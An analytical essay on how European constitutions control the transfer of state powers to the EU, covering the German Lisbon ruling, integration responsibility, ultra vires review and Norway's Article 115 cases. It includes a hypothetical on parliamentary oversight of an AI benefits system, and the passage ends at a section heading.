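Many transfers of power, each limited and revocable, could together leave the Bundestag with very little to do. Paragraph 246 of the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment therefore requires the Bundestag and the government it supports to keep "a formative influence on political developments in Germany", so that elections serve their purpose. Either the Bundestag must retain tasks and powers of substantial political significance, or the federal government, which answers to the Bundestag, must have decisive influence on European decisions. The second option becomes harder to rely on as majority voting spreads, because the government has less influence when other states can outvote it.

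The judges held that Germany must keep enough room to shape its own economic, cultural and social conditions. They did not require a state to keep any fixed quantity or type of powers, and they accepted a political union in which the states make law together even in areas traditionally at the core of the state. But paragraph 252 lists five areas that "have always been considered crucial" to democratic self-government, and the paragraphs after it explain what must stay with Germany in each.

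| Area | What Germany must keep | What it may share |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | Substantial freedom to decide what to punish and how severely | Common rules for specific cross-border matters, under narrow conditions |
| Police and military force | The Bundestag's consent to each deployment of troops abroad | Joint command centres, a common pool of forces and arms procurement |
| Taxing and spending | The Bundestag's overall responsibility for the budget, with real room to decide | Obligations that affect the budget without removing that room |
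| Social policy | The fundamental decisions, and the main responsibility for a minimum standard of living | Coordination, up to gradual approximation |
| Culture, including schools, family law, language and religion | The fundamental decisions, such as the design of the school system | What cross-border coordination requires |

The limits differ in strength. The rule on troops is absolute, because the Bundestag's consent is "beyond the reach of European integration". The judges were nearly as firm on taxation, holding that a supranational body could not substantially determine the type and amount of tax citizens pay. Elsewhere they used softer words such as "generally" and "primarily", which leave room to argue over whether a particular treaty breaches the limit.

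The judges justified the list partly by history and partly by how democratic debate works. People disagree about punishment, schooling and welfare because of their values and experiences, which they discuss in a shared language, and the judges thought public attention in Europe was still largely national. They also worried that voters lose track of who is responsible when several levels of government share a decision. Both arguments are about whether voters can follow a decision and punish someone for it at the next election.

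### Identity review

A treaty may be acceptable on the day of ratification, but the EU's institutions go on making law under it for decades. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore claimed a power to check EU acts as they arrive. In an identity review, it examines whether an EU act violates the principles of Articles 1 and 20 that the eternity clause protects. If so, the court can declare the act inapplicable in Germany. (It separately reviews whether EU bodies have exceeded their conferred powers, which lawyers call ultra vires review.)

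In the German court's view, EU law has precedence in Germany because a German law orders the authorities to apply it. By this reasoning, Parliament cannot order them to apply anything that the Basic Law places beyond Parliament's own power, so EU law has no precedence in those matters.

A German refusal to apply an EU act could still breach EU law. The judges denied that their claim conflicted with Germany's duty to cooperate, because the EU treaty obliges the EU to respect national identities. Bieber calls this reasoning self-referential, because it lets each state decide what its duty of loyalty to the others means. The judges narrowed the risk somewhat by letting only their own court rule that an EU act does not apply in Germany, and by describing the review as a response to a "manifest overstepping of boundaries".

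Ireland gave its High Court a similar power by statute after *Costello*, whereas the German court derived its power from the eternity clause.

### What two-thirds can authorise and what needs a new founding act

A two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat can approve new EU powers, give up Germany's veto on defined subjects and take Germany into common military structures. The transfers must stay limited and revocable, and the Bundestag must keep enough matters to decide itself.

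The Bundestag and Bundesrat cannot make Germany a member of a European federal state. The Federal Constitutional Court held that this step "would involve an irrevocable transfer of sovereignty to a new subject" and that only "the directly declared will of the German people" could authorise it. The two bodies exist under the Basic Law and have no mandate to give up the state it establishes. According to the court's press release, joining a European federal state would require a new constitution.

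Germany also may not gradually become part of a European federal state without deciding to. If the EU came to exercise the powers of a federal state without a matching level of democracy, Germany would have to press for change and, in an extreme case, refuse to take part any further.

The judges left open whether the German people, when adopting a new constitution, would still have to respect human dignity, freedom and equality because these are universal. So under the judgment, some things would require a new constitution, and others might not be lawful even then.

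It is not entirely clear what would count as a founding act. According to the Basic Law's preamble, the German people adopted it "in the exercise of their constituent power". But there was no referendum. The parliaments of more than two-thirds of the participating Länder ratified it in May 1949, according to the official translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. At reunification in 1990, the two German governments saw a new constitution with a referendum as one possible route, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior, but chose to have East Germany join the existing federation instead. Both parliaments approved this by two-thirds majorities.

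The court would therefore demand more direct consent for a European federation than Germans gave to the Basic Law or to reunification. This is defensible, since neither of those steps placed the country permanently under a higher authority. But the judges were setting a new standard, with no earlier German practice to support it.

Dieter Grimm, a law professor and former judge of the court, largely defends the judgment but thinks it requires too much here. Grimm (2009), in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, agrees that only the people could approve such a step, but argues that parliament could amend the Basic Law to allow a referendum on it, without replacing the constitution. The practical difference is large, because drafting a new constitution would reopen every basic right and institution to settle one question. Grimm's route works only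 if the eternity clause does not itself forbid the step.

### Does the eternity clause protect statehood?

Article 79(3) protects the federal structure and the principles of Articles 1 and 20. It does not mention sovereign statehood, and Bieber points out that the word "sovereignty" appears nowhere in the Basic Law (although "sovereign powers" does). The court read statehood into the clause by stating briefly that the Basic Law presupposes and guarantees Germany's sovereign statehood. Halberstam and Möllers call the idea that the clause protects statehood "an academic invention of the 1980s". Schönberger adds that the judges never explained why a clause against dictatorship should apply to a dispute about how democratic states share their powers.

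Grimm responds well to the narrowest version of this objection by pointing out that courts often rely on concepts a text does not use, as the European Court of Justice did with primacy in *Costa v ENEL*. But this only shows that the text's silence does not settle the matter. Parliament can amend an ordinary constitutional provision that a court has misread, but it has no remedy if the court misreads the eternity clause. That is a reason to ask for stronger textual support than usual, but the judges offered less than usual.

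Grimm also concedes that the judgment should have said more about the weakest step in its reasoning. The court's conclusion would follow if democracy could exist only within a nation state, but a European federation might preserve the principles of Article 20 at a higher level. The better argument for involving the people comes from Article 20 itself. If all state authority derives from the people, their representatives need their permission to give it away permanently. This supports a referendum, but it does not show that a referendum held under the present constitution would be insufficient.

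### Why these five areas?

The court's claim that its five areas have "always" been crucial is hard to defend historically. All of the critics point out that the list omits currency, a classic state power that Germany had already given up for the euro. Halberstam and Möllers add that it omits civil law, even though a single civil code was central to the new German nation state. Yet it includes religion, which was part of the international settlement at Westphalia in 1648, often treated as the origin of modern sovereignty. They conclude that the court took the "leftovers of European integration" and relabelled them as the essence of a state. They also observe that the five areas match the subjects of the bridging clauses at issue in the case.

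Schönberger expects this to freeze the division of powers as it happened to stand in 2009. If every member state agreed to move part of tax or nationality law to the EU, why should two-thirds of each German chamber be unable to agree as well?

Grimm reads the list more modestly, as a "warning sign". On his reading, the judges did not forbid EU legislation in the five areas or attach any automatic consequence to it, but a treaty that touches those areas calls for closer scrutiny. This fits most of the text, including the judges' refusal to reserve a fixed set of powers, but not the parts on troops and taxes, which do contain prohibitions. The judges' argument about public debate is more persuasive than their appeal to history, because it gives a reason to worry about losing decisions that voters care about and can follow, whether or not the state has always made them. But to apply that argument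 honestly, the judges would also have had to ask whether decisions about money are of this kind.

### Who decides how far integration may go?

The last dispute is over whether the court exceeded its role. Its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty had left open whether Germany could join a European federal state. The court answered that question in the Lisbon case, though the case did not require it to, and Schönberger calls this "an unprecedented arrogation of power". Bieber finds it ironic that the judges limited parliament's choices in the name of democracy. Halberstam and Möllers object to the suggestion that the eternity clause might bind even the people when they make a new constitution. If it did, Germany would have no lawful way to join a European federation.

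The critics also argue that the court's reasoning puts the EU in a trap. The court faulted the European Parliament because a vote in a small member state can weigh about twelve times as much as one in a large state. Yet if the EU gave every vote equal weight and let its parliament choose a government, it would move closer to being the federal state that Germany is not allowed to join. Grimm admits that the reasoning looks like a trap in places, but answers that the court demands full democracy only from a state, and that the EU needs as much democratic legitimacy as its powers call for.

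Grimm's main defence is that EU powers had grown without anyone deciding that they should. The treaties define many of these powers by a goal, the common market, rather than by subject. Almost any national law can hinder a market, from divorce law to the protection of monuments. The European Commission and the European Court of Justice could therefore extend the EU's reach by interpretation, and the states would find this very hard to reverse because a treaty change needs every member's agreement. Grimm argues that only the highest national courts could act as a counterweight.

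This is a good reason for some outside check on the EU's powers, and it supports identity review and the ban on Kompetenz-Kompetenz. It is a much weaker justification for the ruling on a federal state, because parliament may overlook a slow loss of its powers but could hardly overlook joining a federation. If two-thirds of both chambers and a majority of voters openly chose to join, the danger of gradual erosion would not explain why they should also have to replace the Basic Law.

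## Parliament's duty to control transfers that grow by themselves

Grimm worried about EU powers that grow through interpretation. The Treaty of Lisbon also contains clauses that let governments change the EU's rules, or act where the treaties give no specific power, without negotiating a new treaty. A parliament that ratified Lisbon was therefore consenting to changes it had not yet seen. German law responded by requiring parliament to consent again to each change.

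### How powers grow without a new treaty

The simplified revision procedure in Article 48(6) of the Treaty on European Union lets the heads of government rewrite any of the 172 articles on the EU's internal policies by a unanimous decision, which each state then approves under its own constitution. The decision may not increase the EU's competences, but the Federal Constitutional Court still thought the German legislature could hardly foresee what it might contain.

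Bridging clauses let the EU replace unanimity with majority voting, without adding to the subjects on which it can act. The general clause covers almost everything except military matters and gives national parliaments six months to object. Special bridging clauses cover named subjects, including the environment, parts of labour law and the EU's long-term budget. Most of these special clauses give national parliaments no right to object.

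A state that agrees to a bridging decision gives up a veto over laws that nobody has drafted yet. The judges did not think the German government's vote for the change was enough consent, because ministers "may not always sufficiently realise" how much of their future veto they are surrendering.

The flexibility clause, Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is the clause that came closest to giving the EU Kompetenz-Kompetenz, the power to decide the extent of its own powers. It lets the Council act, unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent, where the treaties set an objective but provide no power to pursue it. Before the Lisbon Treaty, the clause applied only to the common market. It now covers nearly everything the EU does except foreign policy, and the European Commission need only draw national parliaments' attention to a proposal.

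Interpretation, the route that worried Grimm, needs no clause, and nobody outside the institution votes on it.

### What the Lisbon judgment requires

Integration responsibility rests on the claim, in paragraph 236 of the judgment, that a decision citizens do not make themselves is democratically legitimate only if they can hold parliament to account for it. They cannot do that if parliament granted open-ended authority years earlier, so the programme parliament approves must be specific enough for its members to know roughly what they are agreeing to.

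A treaty that can develop by itself is hard to reconcile with this. Under paragraph 239, Germany must refuse a clause that amounts to a blanket authorisation. It may accept a clause that can be read more narrowly, provided German law adds safeguards that keep parliament in control. The judges chose safeguards for the Lisbon clauses, and made them stricter where parliament could foresee less at ratification. A special bridging clause names its subject in advance, so a vote in parliament is generally enough. The general bridging clause could apply to almost any subject, so it requires a law each time, as does the flexibility clause. Under paragraph 243, any change to the wording of the EU's founding treaties, however minor, also requires a law.

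The Federal Constitutional Court also held that parliament may not approve future changes in the abstract and that its silence does not count as approval. The court did not accept the treaty's six-month right to object as a substitute for ratification. An objection works only if parliament notices the proposal in time and a majority is willing to act, whereas if parliament has to approve, supporters of the change must find the majority. The court reasoned that parliament remains responsible after "the one-time act of granting approval," while others carry out the treaty.

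### How the 2009 Act works

The Bundestag adopted a new set of companion laws on 8 September 2009, ten weeks after the judgment (Bundestag, *The Treaty of Lisbon*). The most important was the Integration Responsibility Act, which mainly controls how Germany's representative may vote in Brussels (published in English as Bundestag, *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*).

| Kind of expansion | What parliament must do | If parliament does nothing |
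|---|---|---|
| Simplified revision, and similar clauses on matters such as EU revenue | Pass a law | Germany cannot approve the change |
| General bridging clause, and the one on family law | Pass a law before the vote; parliament also has a veto | The representative must vote no |
| Special bridging clauses, such as those on foreign policy, the budget and the environment | Adopt a decision in the Bundestag before the vote, and in some areas in the Bundesrat too | The representative must vote no |
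| New areas of crime for EU law, or wider powers for the European Public Prosecutor's Office | Pass a law before the vote | The representative must vote no |
| Flexibility clause | Pass a law before the vote | The representative must vote no |
| Common defence | Adopt a Bundestag decision before the vote and pass a law after it | The representative must vote no |
| Ordinary EU laws on certain criminal and social security matters | It may order the representative to refer the draft to the heads of government | The draft goes ahead |

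The Act treats abstention like approval, because under EU rules an abstention does not block a unanimous decision. The representative must therefore vote against the proposal unless parliament has consented. This reverses the treaty's default for the general bridging clause, under which a national parliament allows the change if it does not object within six months.

The government must tell both chambers about proposals as early as possible. It must explain whether a proposal is necessary and how it would affect the treaties within two weeks of forwarding it. The government can shorten that period for urgent proposals, but the Act still requires the vote.

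### The British referendum locks

Britain went further while it was still a member. The coalition government elected in 2010 had promised a "referendum lock" on any treaty that transferred powers to the EU, according to the *European Union Act 2011 Explanatory Notes* (2011). Yowell (2012) points out in *EU Act 2011* that the statute refers to extensions of the EU's competences or objectives and to reductions in Britain's voting power, rather than to transfers of power. This wording makes the referendum requirement easier to apply, because a lawyer can check whether a treaty removes a veto without having to define sovereignty.

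Section 4 of the UK Parliament's *European Union Act 2011* listed thirteen such changes. If a treaty made any of them, Britain could ratify it only after an Act of Parliament and a referendum. A minister had two months to state, with reasons, whether a treaty made a listed change. The Act exempted the admission of new member states and provisions that applied only to other countries. In 2012 Parliament passed an Act approving the treaty change behind the European Stability Mechanism, the fund at issue in *Pringle*, without a referendum because the change concerned only the euro area.

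The Act left ministers no such judgement to make about bridging clauses on listed subjects, because every use required a referendum. The official notes to the *European Union Act 2011* explain that if voters must approve a treaty that removes a veto, they must logically approve any other method of removing it. The same section covered what the notes call "one-way, irreversible decisions", such as adopting the euro or giving up border controls. The drafters had seen that a government could avoid a rule about treaties by using a different procedure, so they made the referendum requirement depend on a decision's effect.

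The rules for the flexibility clause were more relaxed. The government normally needed an Act of Parliament to use it, but a motion in each House was enough if the matter was urgent, and a ministerial statement was enough to renew or repeat an earlier measure. However, a government that had used the urgent route needed an Act, not just a statement, to renew the measure, so an emergency measure could not become permanent without legislation.

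The UK Parliament repealed the locks with effect from 4 July 2018, as part of the legislation for leaving the EU, when they had little left to protect. But an ordinary Act was enough to remove them, so a Parliament that wanted closer integration could have done the same. The Bundestag can also amend its 2009 Act by ordinary law, but the constitution imposes the duty behind that Act, and the Federal Constitutional Court had already rejected an earlier version for doing too little to fulfil it.

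### Ultra vires review as the backstop

None of these procedures applies when powers expand through interpretation, because there is no proposal to vote on. The German court relies instead on ultra vires review, its check on whether EU bodies have kept to their powers. In May 2020 it used this review to reject a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice for the first time.

The case concerned the European Central Bank (ECB), which has power over monetary policy but not over economic policy in general. In 2015 it launched the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which it and the national central banks bought government bonds to raise inflation to just below 2%. By November 2019 they had bought about €2.1 trillion of securities under the programme. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that the programme was within the ECB's mandate.

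The German Federal Constitutional Court disagreed in *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020). It left open whether the purchases were lawful in substance, but objected that the ECB had not shown that it weighed its inflation target against the programme's effects on savers, tenants, banks and failing companies. The Court of Justice had checked only for "manifest" errors. The German judges thought such a loose test would let the ECB "gradually expand its competences on its own authority", and they called this part of the European judgment incomprehensible and not binding on them.

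They also found that the German government and the Bundestag had violated voters' rights by failing to challenge the ECB. Integration responsibility therefore requires parliament to act even when nobody has asked it for anything. Both had to press the ECB for a proper assessment and keep monitoring the programme. Germany's central bank had to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB provided that assessment.

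The ECB supplied documents, the Bundestag accepted them as sufficient in July 2020, and the German central bank continued to take part. Agence Europe's *Karlsruhe Court ruling on ECB ‘quantitative easing’* reports that the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them on 2 December that year. According to EU Law Live's *Commission closes infringement proceedings against Germany*, the German government had given "very strong commitments" that it recognised the primacy of EU law. These commitments did not settle the disagreement, because a government cannot promise how an independent court will rule.

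The German Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that EU law would stop being uniform if every national court could readily decide whether EU acts were valid. But if no national court could do so, EU bodies would have sole authority over the limits of their own powers. As a compromise, the Court steps in only when a breach is manifest and structurally significant. Giegerich (2021) complains that the judges did not even consider putting further questions to the Court of Justice before rejecting its ruling. The criticism seems fair, since a second exchange would have done little harm compared with a direct clash between the two courts.

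The Court of Justice does not accept the compromise. In December 2025 it ruled against Poland, whose constitutional court had rejected parts of the EU treaties as the Court of Justice interpreted them. According to *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026), the ruling means that national constitutional courts cannot override EU law through either ultra vires or identity review. A former Polish prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation" of power (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court*, 2025).

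Poland also shows how a government could abuse the doctrine. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025) cites serious irregularities in the appointment of the Polish court's president and three of its judges, and concludes that the court is not an independent tribunal. A government that chooses its own judges can have them declare unwelcome obligations ultra vires, so the value of the backstop depends on the court's independence.

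### Do parliaments use these powers?

Parliaments do vote when the law requires it. German law requires an Act before the government may agree to change the statute of the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm. The Bundestag passed one on 14 March 2019 and the Bundesrat consented the next day, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Erteilung der Zustimmung nach § 7 Absatz 2* (2019). The Bundesrat consented to another such Act that June. In Britain, TSO's two-page *European Union (Approvals) Act 2013* (2013) approved a batch of flexibility-clause measures and a decision on the number of European commissioners. The UK Parliament's *European Union (Approvals) Act 2014* (2014) approved more measures.

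A run of approvals is weak evidence of whether the requirement works, even if it looks like parliament is approving transfers without much scrutiny. Ministers who know they need a law will avoid agreeing to something parliament would reject, so the requirement could be working well without parliament ever refusing. It is also not a serious problem if members spend little time on the statute of a bank.

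The PSPP is more troubling. The programme was worth some two trillion euros and affected nearly everyone in the euro area, and the court found that the Bundestag had failed in its duty to question it. The Bundestag then accepted the ECB's explanation within the three months allowed. The explanation may have been good, but the majority in a parliamentary system keeps the government in office and has little to gain from publicly fighting something the government is content with.

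German law makes some allowance for this. A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to sue in the Court of Justice over an EU law that they think should have been left to the member states. The Federal Constitutional Court approved of this power because it lets the opposition assert parliament's rights when the majority would rather not. The 2009 Act gives the minority no equivalent power when transferred powers grow slowly through interpretation, which is when a majority can most easily ignore the change.

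### A benefits system that changes every few months

Suppose a parliament passes a law that lets an AI system decide claims for a disability benefit, with a caseworker confirming each refusal. The supplier replaces the model every four months, and the ministry keeps giving the system new data and new tasks. If Germany's rules on transferring powers to the EU applied to this system, which changes would need parliament's approval?

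Extending the system to housing benefit, or letting it impose penalties for false claims, would need a new law. Either change resembles adding an area of crime to the EU's list. The answer is less clear for new data, such as bank statements, because it depends on the existing law's wording. If the law lists the records the system may use, parliament has to amend it to add bank statements. If the law says only "relevant information", the ministry can add them by interpretation, which would be a reason to list the permitted records.

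Removing the caseworker's confirmation works like a bridging clause, because the AI system decides the same claims as before but the caseworker can no longer refuse its decisions. If the original law specifically provided for removing this check for this benefit, a vote in parliament would be enough. If it let the ministry remove human checks wherever it saw fit, each removal would need a new law. A clause allowing the AI system to do whatever the aims of the benefits system require would be a flexibility clause, and the ministry would need a new law each time it relied on it. Security fixes and faster servers would need no approval, since they carry out what parliament has already agreed to.

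The new model is the hard case. Suppose the law, data and scope stay the same, but the replacement model gives more weight to gaps in medical records, and refusals of claimants with mental illness rise from 30% to 32%. Paragraph 243 requires a law when the wording changes, but here it has not. The supplier could give parliament a file of several billion numbers and a page of release notes, but neither is a rule that a member could read, debate and amend. The ministry may not know about the shift until claimants complain. The German test also depends on what parliament could foresee when it consented, and even the supplier might not have foreseen this change.

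When a new AI model changes how a ministry decides, the nearest European equivalent is the expansion of EU powers by interpretation, so the remedy would be review after the event. In one respect the PSPP ruling suits software better than the rules on treaty amendments do, because the judges looked at what the bond-buying programme did to savers and tenants. They asked for a record of how those effects had been weighed, and required more justification the longer the programme ran. A ministry under the same duty would have to measure how each new model changed its decisions and explain why the change was acceptable.

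But a court applying the German standard would intervene only against a manifest and structurally significant breach, and an update that adds two percentage points would not qualify. Three such updates a year for three years would add 18 points, though no single update would have looked serious. To catch the cumulative change, somebody would have to compare each model with the one parliament originally approved as well as with its predecessor.

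The German rule on silence is also harder to apply to AI. When the Bundestag does not vote on a bridging clause, the old voting rule stays in place and the EU can keep working as before. But an old AI model may have security flaws, or its supplier may stop maintaining it. If parliament fails to approve the replacement, claimants could be left with the worse system, and ministers would soon ask for an urgent procedure that avoids the vote.

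## The majorities that constitutions require

Germany's rules on integration responsibility determine when parliament must vote on a transfer. Constitutions also differ in which transfers need more than an ordinary majority and in how many members must agree. The table lists the special procedure in nine states, with each fraction converted into seats in the current parliament.

| State and provision | What triggers the procedure | Majority required | In seats |
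|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, section 20 | Delegating state powers to an international authority | Five-sixths of all members, or an ordinary majority and a referendum | 150 of 179 |
| Norway, Article 115 | Letting an organisation Norway belongs to make decisions that bind directly in Norway | Three-quarters of the votes, with two-thirds of members present | 127 of 169 if all vote |
| Sweden, Instrument of Government, chapter 10, article 6 | Transferring decision-making power within EU cooperation | Three-quarters of the votes and over half of all members, or two votes with an election between them | 262 of 349 if all vote |
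| Finland, section 94 | A transfer significant for Finland's sovereignty | Two-thirds of the votes | 134 of 200 if all vote |
| Poland, Article 90 | Delegating powers of state organs "in relation to certain matters" | Two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, with half the members present, or a referendum | 307 of 460 and 67 of 100 if all vote |
| Greece, Article 28(2) | Vesting constitutional powers in an international organisation | Three-fifths of all members | 180 of 300 |
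| Germany, Articles 23(1) and 79(2) | EU treaty changes and comparable rules that amend or supplement the Basic Law | Two-thirds of all Bundestag members and of the Bundesrat's votes | 420 of 630 and 46 of 69 |
| France, Articles 54 and 89 | A treaty that conflicts with the constitution, which must change first | Approval by both chambers, then a referendum or three-fifths of the votes in a joint session | 555 of 925 if all vote |
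| Israel, Basic Law on Jerusalem | Changing the ban on transferring authority over Jerusalem to a foreign body | Two-thirds of all members | 80 of 120 |

### What the fractions leave out

Denmark, Greece, Germany and Israel calculate the required majority from all members, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. Norway, Sweden, Finland and Poland calculate it from the votes cast. At the lowest attendance Norway's constitution allows, 85 members could approve a transfer, which is a bare majority of the whole Storting, the Norwegian parliament. In Poland's lower house, 154 of the 460 deputies could approve one at minimum attendance.

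Denmark's five-sixths is the highest share in the table, but a bill that wins only an ordinary majority can still pass. Under section 20, in the translation published by WIPO, such a bill goes to the voters if the government maintains it. They reject it only if a majority votes no and the no votes amount to at least 30% of the electorate. So 30 members of the Danish parliament can force a referendum but can't stop a transfer on their own, whereas 211 members of the Bundestag can. A government can still lose the referendum. Danish voters narrowly rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU, in 1992, though most of their parliament had backed it, and they accepted it the next year only after Denmark had obtained exemptions.

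Article 28 of the Greek constitution, as given in Constitute's *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*, requires 180 votes to vest powers in an international organisation, but only 151 to "limit the exercise of national sovereignty". The text does not explain how to distinguish the two, although a government needs 29 fewer votes if it treats a measure as a limit on sovereignty.

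Before a treaty is put to a vote in France, the president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, or any 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the treaty is compatible with the constitution. One of the Council's tests is whether the treaty affects the "essential conditions" for exercising national sovereignty. If it does, France must amend its constitution before ratifying. It did so for the Treaty of Lisbon in February 2008, when the two chambers, sitting together at Versailles, approved the amendment by 560 votes to 181.

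*The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* explains that changing Israel's ban on transferring authority over Jerusalem to a foreign body required 61 votes from 2000 and has required 80 since 2018. But 61 members can change the clause that imposes the 80-vote requirement, so a bare majority could repeal the requirement first and then the ban.

### Norway's exception for minor transfers

Norway is outside the EU but applies much of its single-market law through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, as do Iceland and Liechtenstein. Many EU laws let an agency make decisions that bind companies directly. For these three states, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which they set up themselves, usually makes the formal decision, which largely mirrors the EU's.

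Article 115 of the Norwegian constitution, adopted in 1962, was written for transfers of power to international organisations. It exempts organisations whose decisions bind Norway only under international law, meaning that Norwegian authorities must still act before anyone in the country has to obey. It would therefore not have covered the foreign policy duties that needed a referendum in *Crotty*. It does cover decisions that bind people and companies directly, and the text makes no exception for small ones.

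According to the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), the Storting has used Article 115 only twice, to join the EEA in 1992 and the EU's system of financial supervision in 2016. It has used the exception for 22 other transfers in the EEA field, approving them by simple majority under Article 26, the general clause on treaties, because it considered each of them "of limited significance".

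In 2020 the Storting asked the Supreme Court of Norway whether this was lawful, as it prepared to give the EU's railway agency powers over train operators and manufacturers. All 19 participating judges said yes in *Høyesteretts betenkning om hvorvidt Stortinget med hjemmel i Grunnloven § 26 annet* (2021). They conceded that neither article mentions the exception, but found that the wording of Article 26 leaves room for it. They relied mainly on the Storting's practice since 1992, much of it unanimous. They also thought the size of the majority should depend on how much is at stake. A simple majority can accept a treaty that obliges Norway to rewrite large parts of its private law, so they thought it would be very formalistic to require three-quarters before a foreign agency may approve a minor certificate.

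The legal scholar Eirik Holmøyvik had objected that this lets a simple majority decide whether a larger one is needed, which defeats a rule meant to protect the minority. The Supreme Court of Norway gave the objection considerable weight, but answered that the practice had had broad support and that no fixed group of parties had used it to push through transfers that the others would have blocked. This describes the past fairly, but restraint during broad agreement is weak evidence of how a majority will act when agreement breaks down, which is when a minority most needs the protection.

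Danish lawyers took the stricter view of their own, similar provision. At a meeting of Nordic jurists in 1954, a year after Denmark adopted section 20, Danish constitutional scholars held that no transfer would be possible without that section.

### The energy case

Agreement had already broken down in 2018, over the EU's third package of energy market laws. The package let the EFTA Surveillance Authority settle disputes between national regulators about the use of cross-border power cables, basing its decisions on drafts from the EU's energy agency, ACER. The Norwegian regulator must carry out these decisions, and the government may not instruct it otherwise. The authority could also demand information from energy companies and fine them up to 1% of annual turnover for withholding it.

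Opponents in the Storting proposed using the three-quarters procedure and lost by 72 votes to 24. Only 96 members voted, fewer than the 113 who must be present under Article 115. The Storting then consented under Article 26. The campaign group No to the EU sued, and the state argued that the courts should not hear the case. The Supreme Court let it proceed in a 2021 order, summarised in the court's *No to the EU may bring an action against the State*.

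In October 2023, the Supreme Court of Norway unanimously ruled against No to the EU on the merits, with 17 judges sitting. The court considered the kind of power transferred, how clearly its field was limited, how far Norway took part in the decisions, whether Norwegian authorities could repair any harm, and which social and political interests were affected. Although electricity is important to society, the authority could not set prices, order new cables or ban exports, and it could step in only when national regulators failed to agree or jointly asked it to. The judges thought any effect of its decisions on Norwegian prices would be marginal compared with the effect of the cables themselves and the common market Norway had already joined.

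Most of what the campaigners disliked came from the common market, which binds Norway only under international law and so falls outside Article 115. The court was comparing a small power with a very large commitment, for which the constitution had never required a three-quarters majority.

### Are small transfers added up?

A government could transfer ten minor powers over twenty years that would have needed a three-quarters majority if transferred together. The 2021 opinion assumed that there must be some limit on such step-by-step transfers. No to the EU argued that the energy package should be judged together with earlier transfers in the same field, and the court of appeal had agreed on that point.

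The Supreme Court of Norway held in 2023 that the Storting may add up earlier transfers but has no duty to. It found nothing in the constitution's wording or drafting history to support a duty, and no case in which the Storting had added transfers up. Norway gave powers to the EU's aviation safety agency in three rounds, and each time the Storting assessed only the newest transfer. The second round added fines, and the 2021 opinion records that the justice ministry's lawyers had doubted whether the transfer was still minor. The committees approved it without mentioning the doubt.

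The judges admitted that it may seem illogical for the required majority to depend on how a government packages its proposals, and that this creates a risk of circumvention. But they saw two practical problems with the alternative, because somebody would have to define what counts as the same field and decide how many years to look back. They left open whether exceptional cases might be different.

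The practical problems are real, but courts and ministries often draw lines of this sort. The argument from practice is weaker. The Storting's majority had never added transfers up, and the court took this as evidence that the majority did not have to, even though the rule is meant to restrain the majority. The case itself shows the consequences. The court considered the powers in the 2018 package together because they arrived together. Four further energy regulations, at least one of which transferred more power, reached the Storting separately in 2021, and it approved them by simple majority too.

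German law does slightly better here. It has no running total of transfers either, but the test in the Lisbon judgment is whether the Bundestag still has enough power, which depends on every earlier transfer as well as the new one. The test works only as a last resort, however, because a parliament can give away a great deal of power before it has too little left.

The classification of a measure can also change. Harper (2026), in *Prosedyreforordningen på 1-2-3*, a factsheet for No to the EU, describes an EU regulation that would let the EFTA Surveillance Authority demand information from companies in state aid cases and fine them. According to Harper, the justice ministry's lawyers concluded in 2014 that the regulation needed a three-quarters majority, but now accept a simple majority. Harper campaigns against the regulation, and the lawyers may have had good reasons, but a test with this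 many factors makes such a reversal easy. Three members of the left-wing Red Party have proposed amending both articles to clarify the threshold. In *Grunnlovsforslag 9* (Stortinget), they complain that the Storting has given up far-reaching powers without using the procedure created for that purpose.

### How closely courts check the choice

Norwegian courts review some parts of the constitution more strictly than others. They are strictest on personal liberty, less strict on economic rights, and mostly defer to the Storting on how the branches of government work together. The Supreme Court of Norway applied the middle level of review to the choice between Articles 26 and 115. The choice looks like a matter of procedure, which would mean deference, but the court reasoned that Article 115's three-quarters rule guarantees the public that nobody can transfer sovereign powers without broad support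 among its representatives.

At that level, the Storting's view prevails unless the procedure was unconstitutional beyond reasonable doubt. The Storting gets this deference only if it had enough information, applied the right criteria and actually made the assessment, so a general assurance that somebody has checked the constitution counts for little. None of this affected the result in the energy case, which the judges thought was clear.

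### Denmark's "defined extent"

Section 20 of the Danish constitution also limits what even a five-sixths majority can approve. It permits delegation only *i nærmere bestemt omfang*, roughly "to a defined extent". A group of citizens argued that the Maastricht Treaty failed this test, partly because of an earlier version of the flexibility clause. Before ruling on that argument, the Danish Supreme Court held in 1996 that the citizens could sue, because the treaty transferred law-making power over matters important to the whole population.

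Denmark's Supreme Court dismissed the claim in *Carlsen v Rasmussen* in April 1998, but set out what section 20 of the constitution requires of a statute that delegates powers. The statute must state which powers it transfers, by subject and type, so that the extent of the transfer can be assessed. It may describe the subjects broadly and leave room for interpretation. Like the German court, the judges ruled out Kompetenz-Kompetenz, the power of an organisation to decide the extent of its own powers. They also held that the Council could not use the flexibility clause to go beyond the treaty's limits, even by unanimous vote. A Danish minister would have to oppose any proposal that did so, unless Denmark first made a new delegation under section 20.

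The Danish court also kept the power to refuse to apply an EU act that clearly exceeded the powers Denmark had delegated, even if the European Court of Justice had upheld it. It used similar reasoning in *Ajos* in 2016. The European court had derived a ban on age discrimination from unwritten general principles, and the Danish court held that Denmark's accession law did not give such a principle priority over a Danish statute in a dispute between private parties.

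A definition of this kind partly serves the purpose that Norway's addition rule might have served. If each delegation has stated limits, expanding the power beyond them requires a new delegation. But a power defined broadly at the start can grow for decades without exceeding its limits.

### The patent court that 35 members approved

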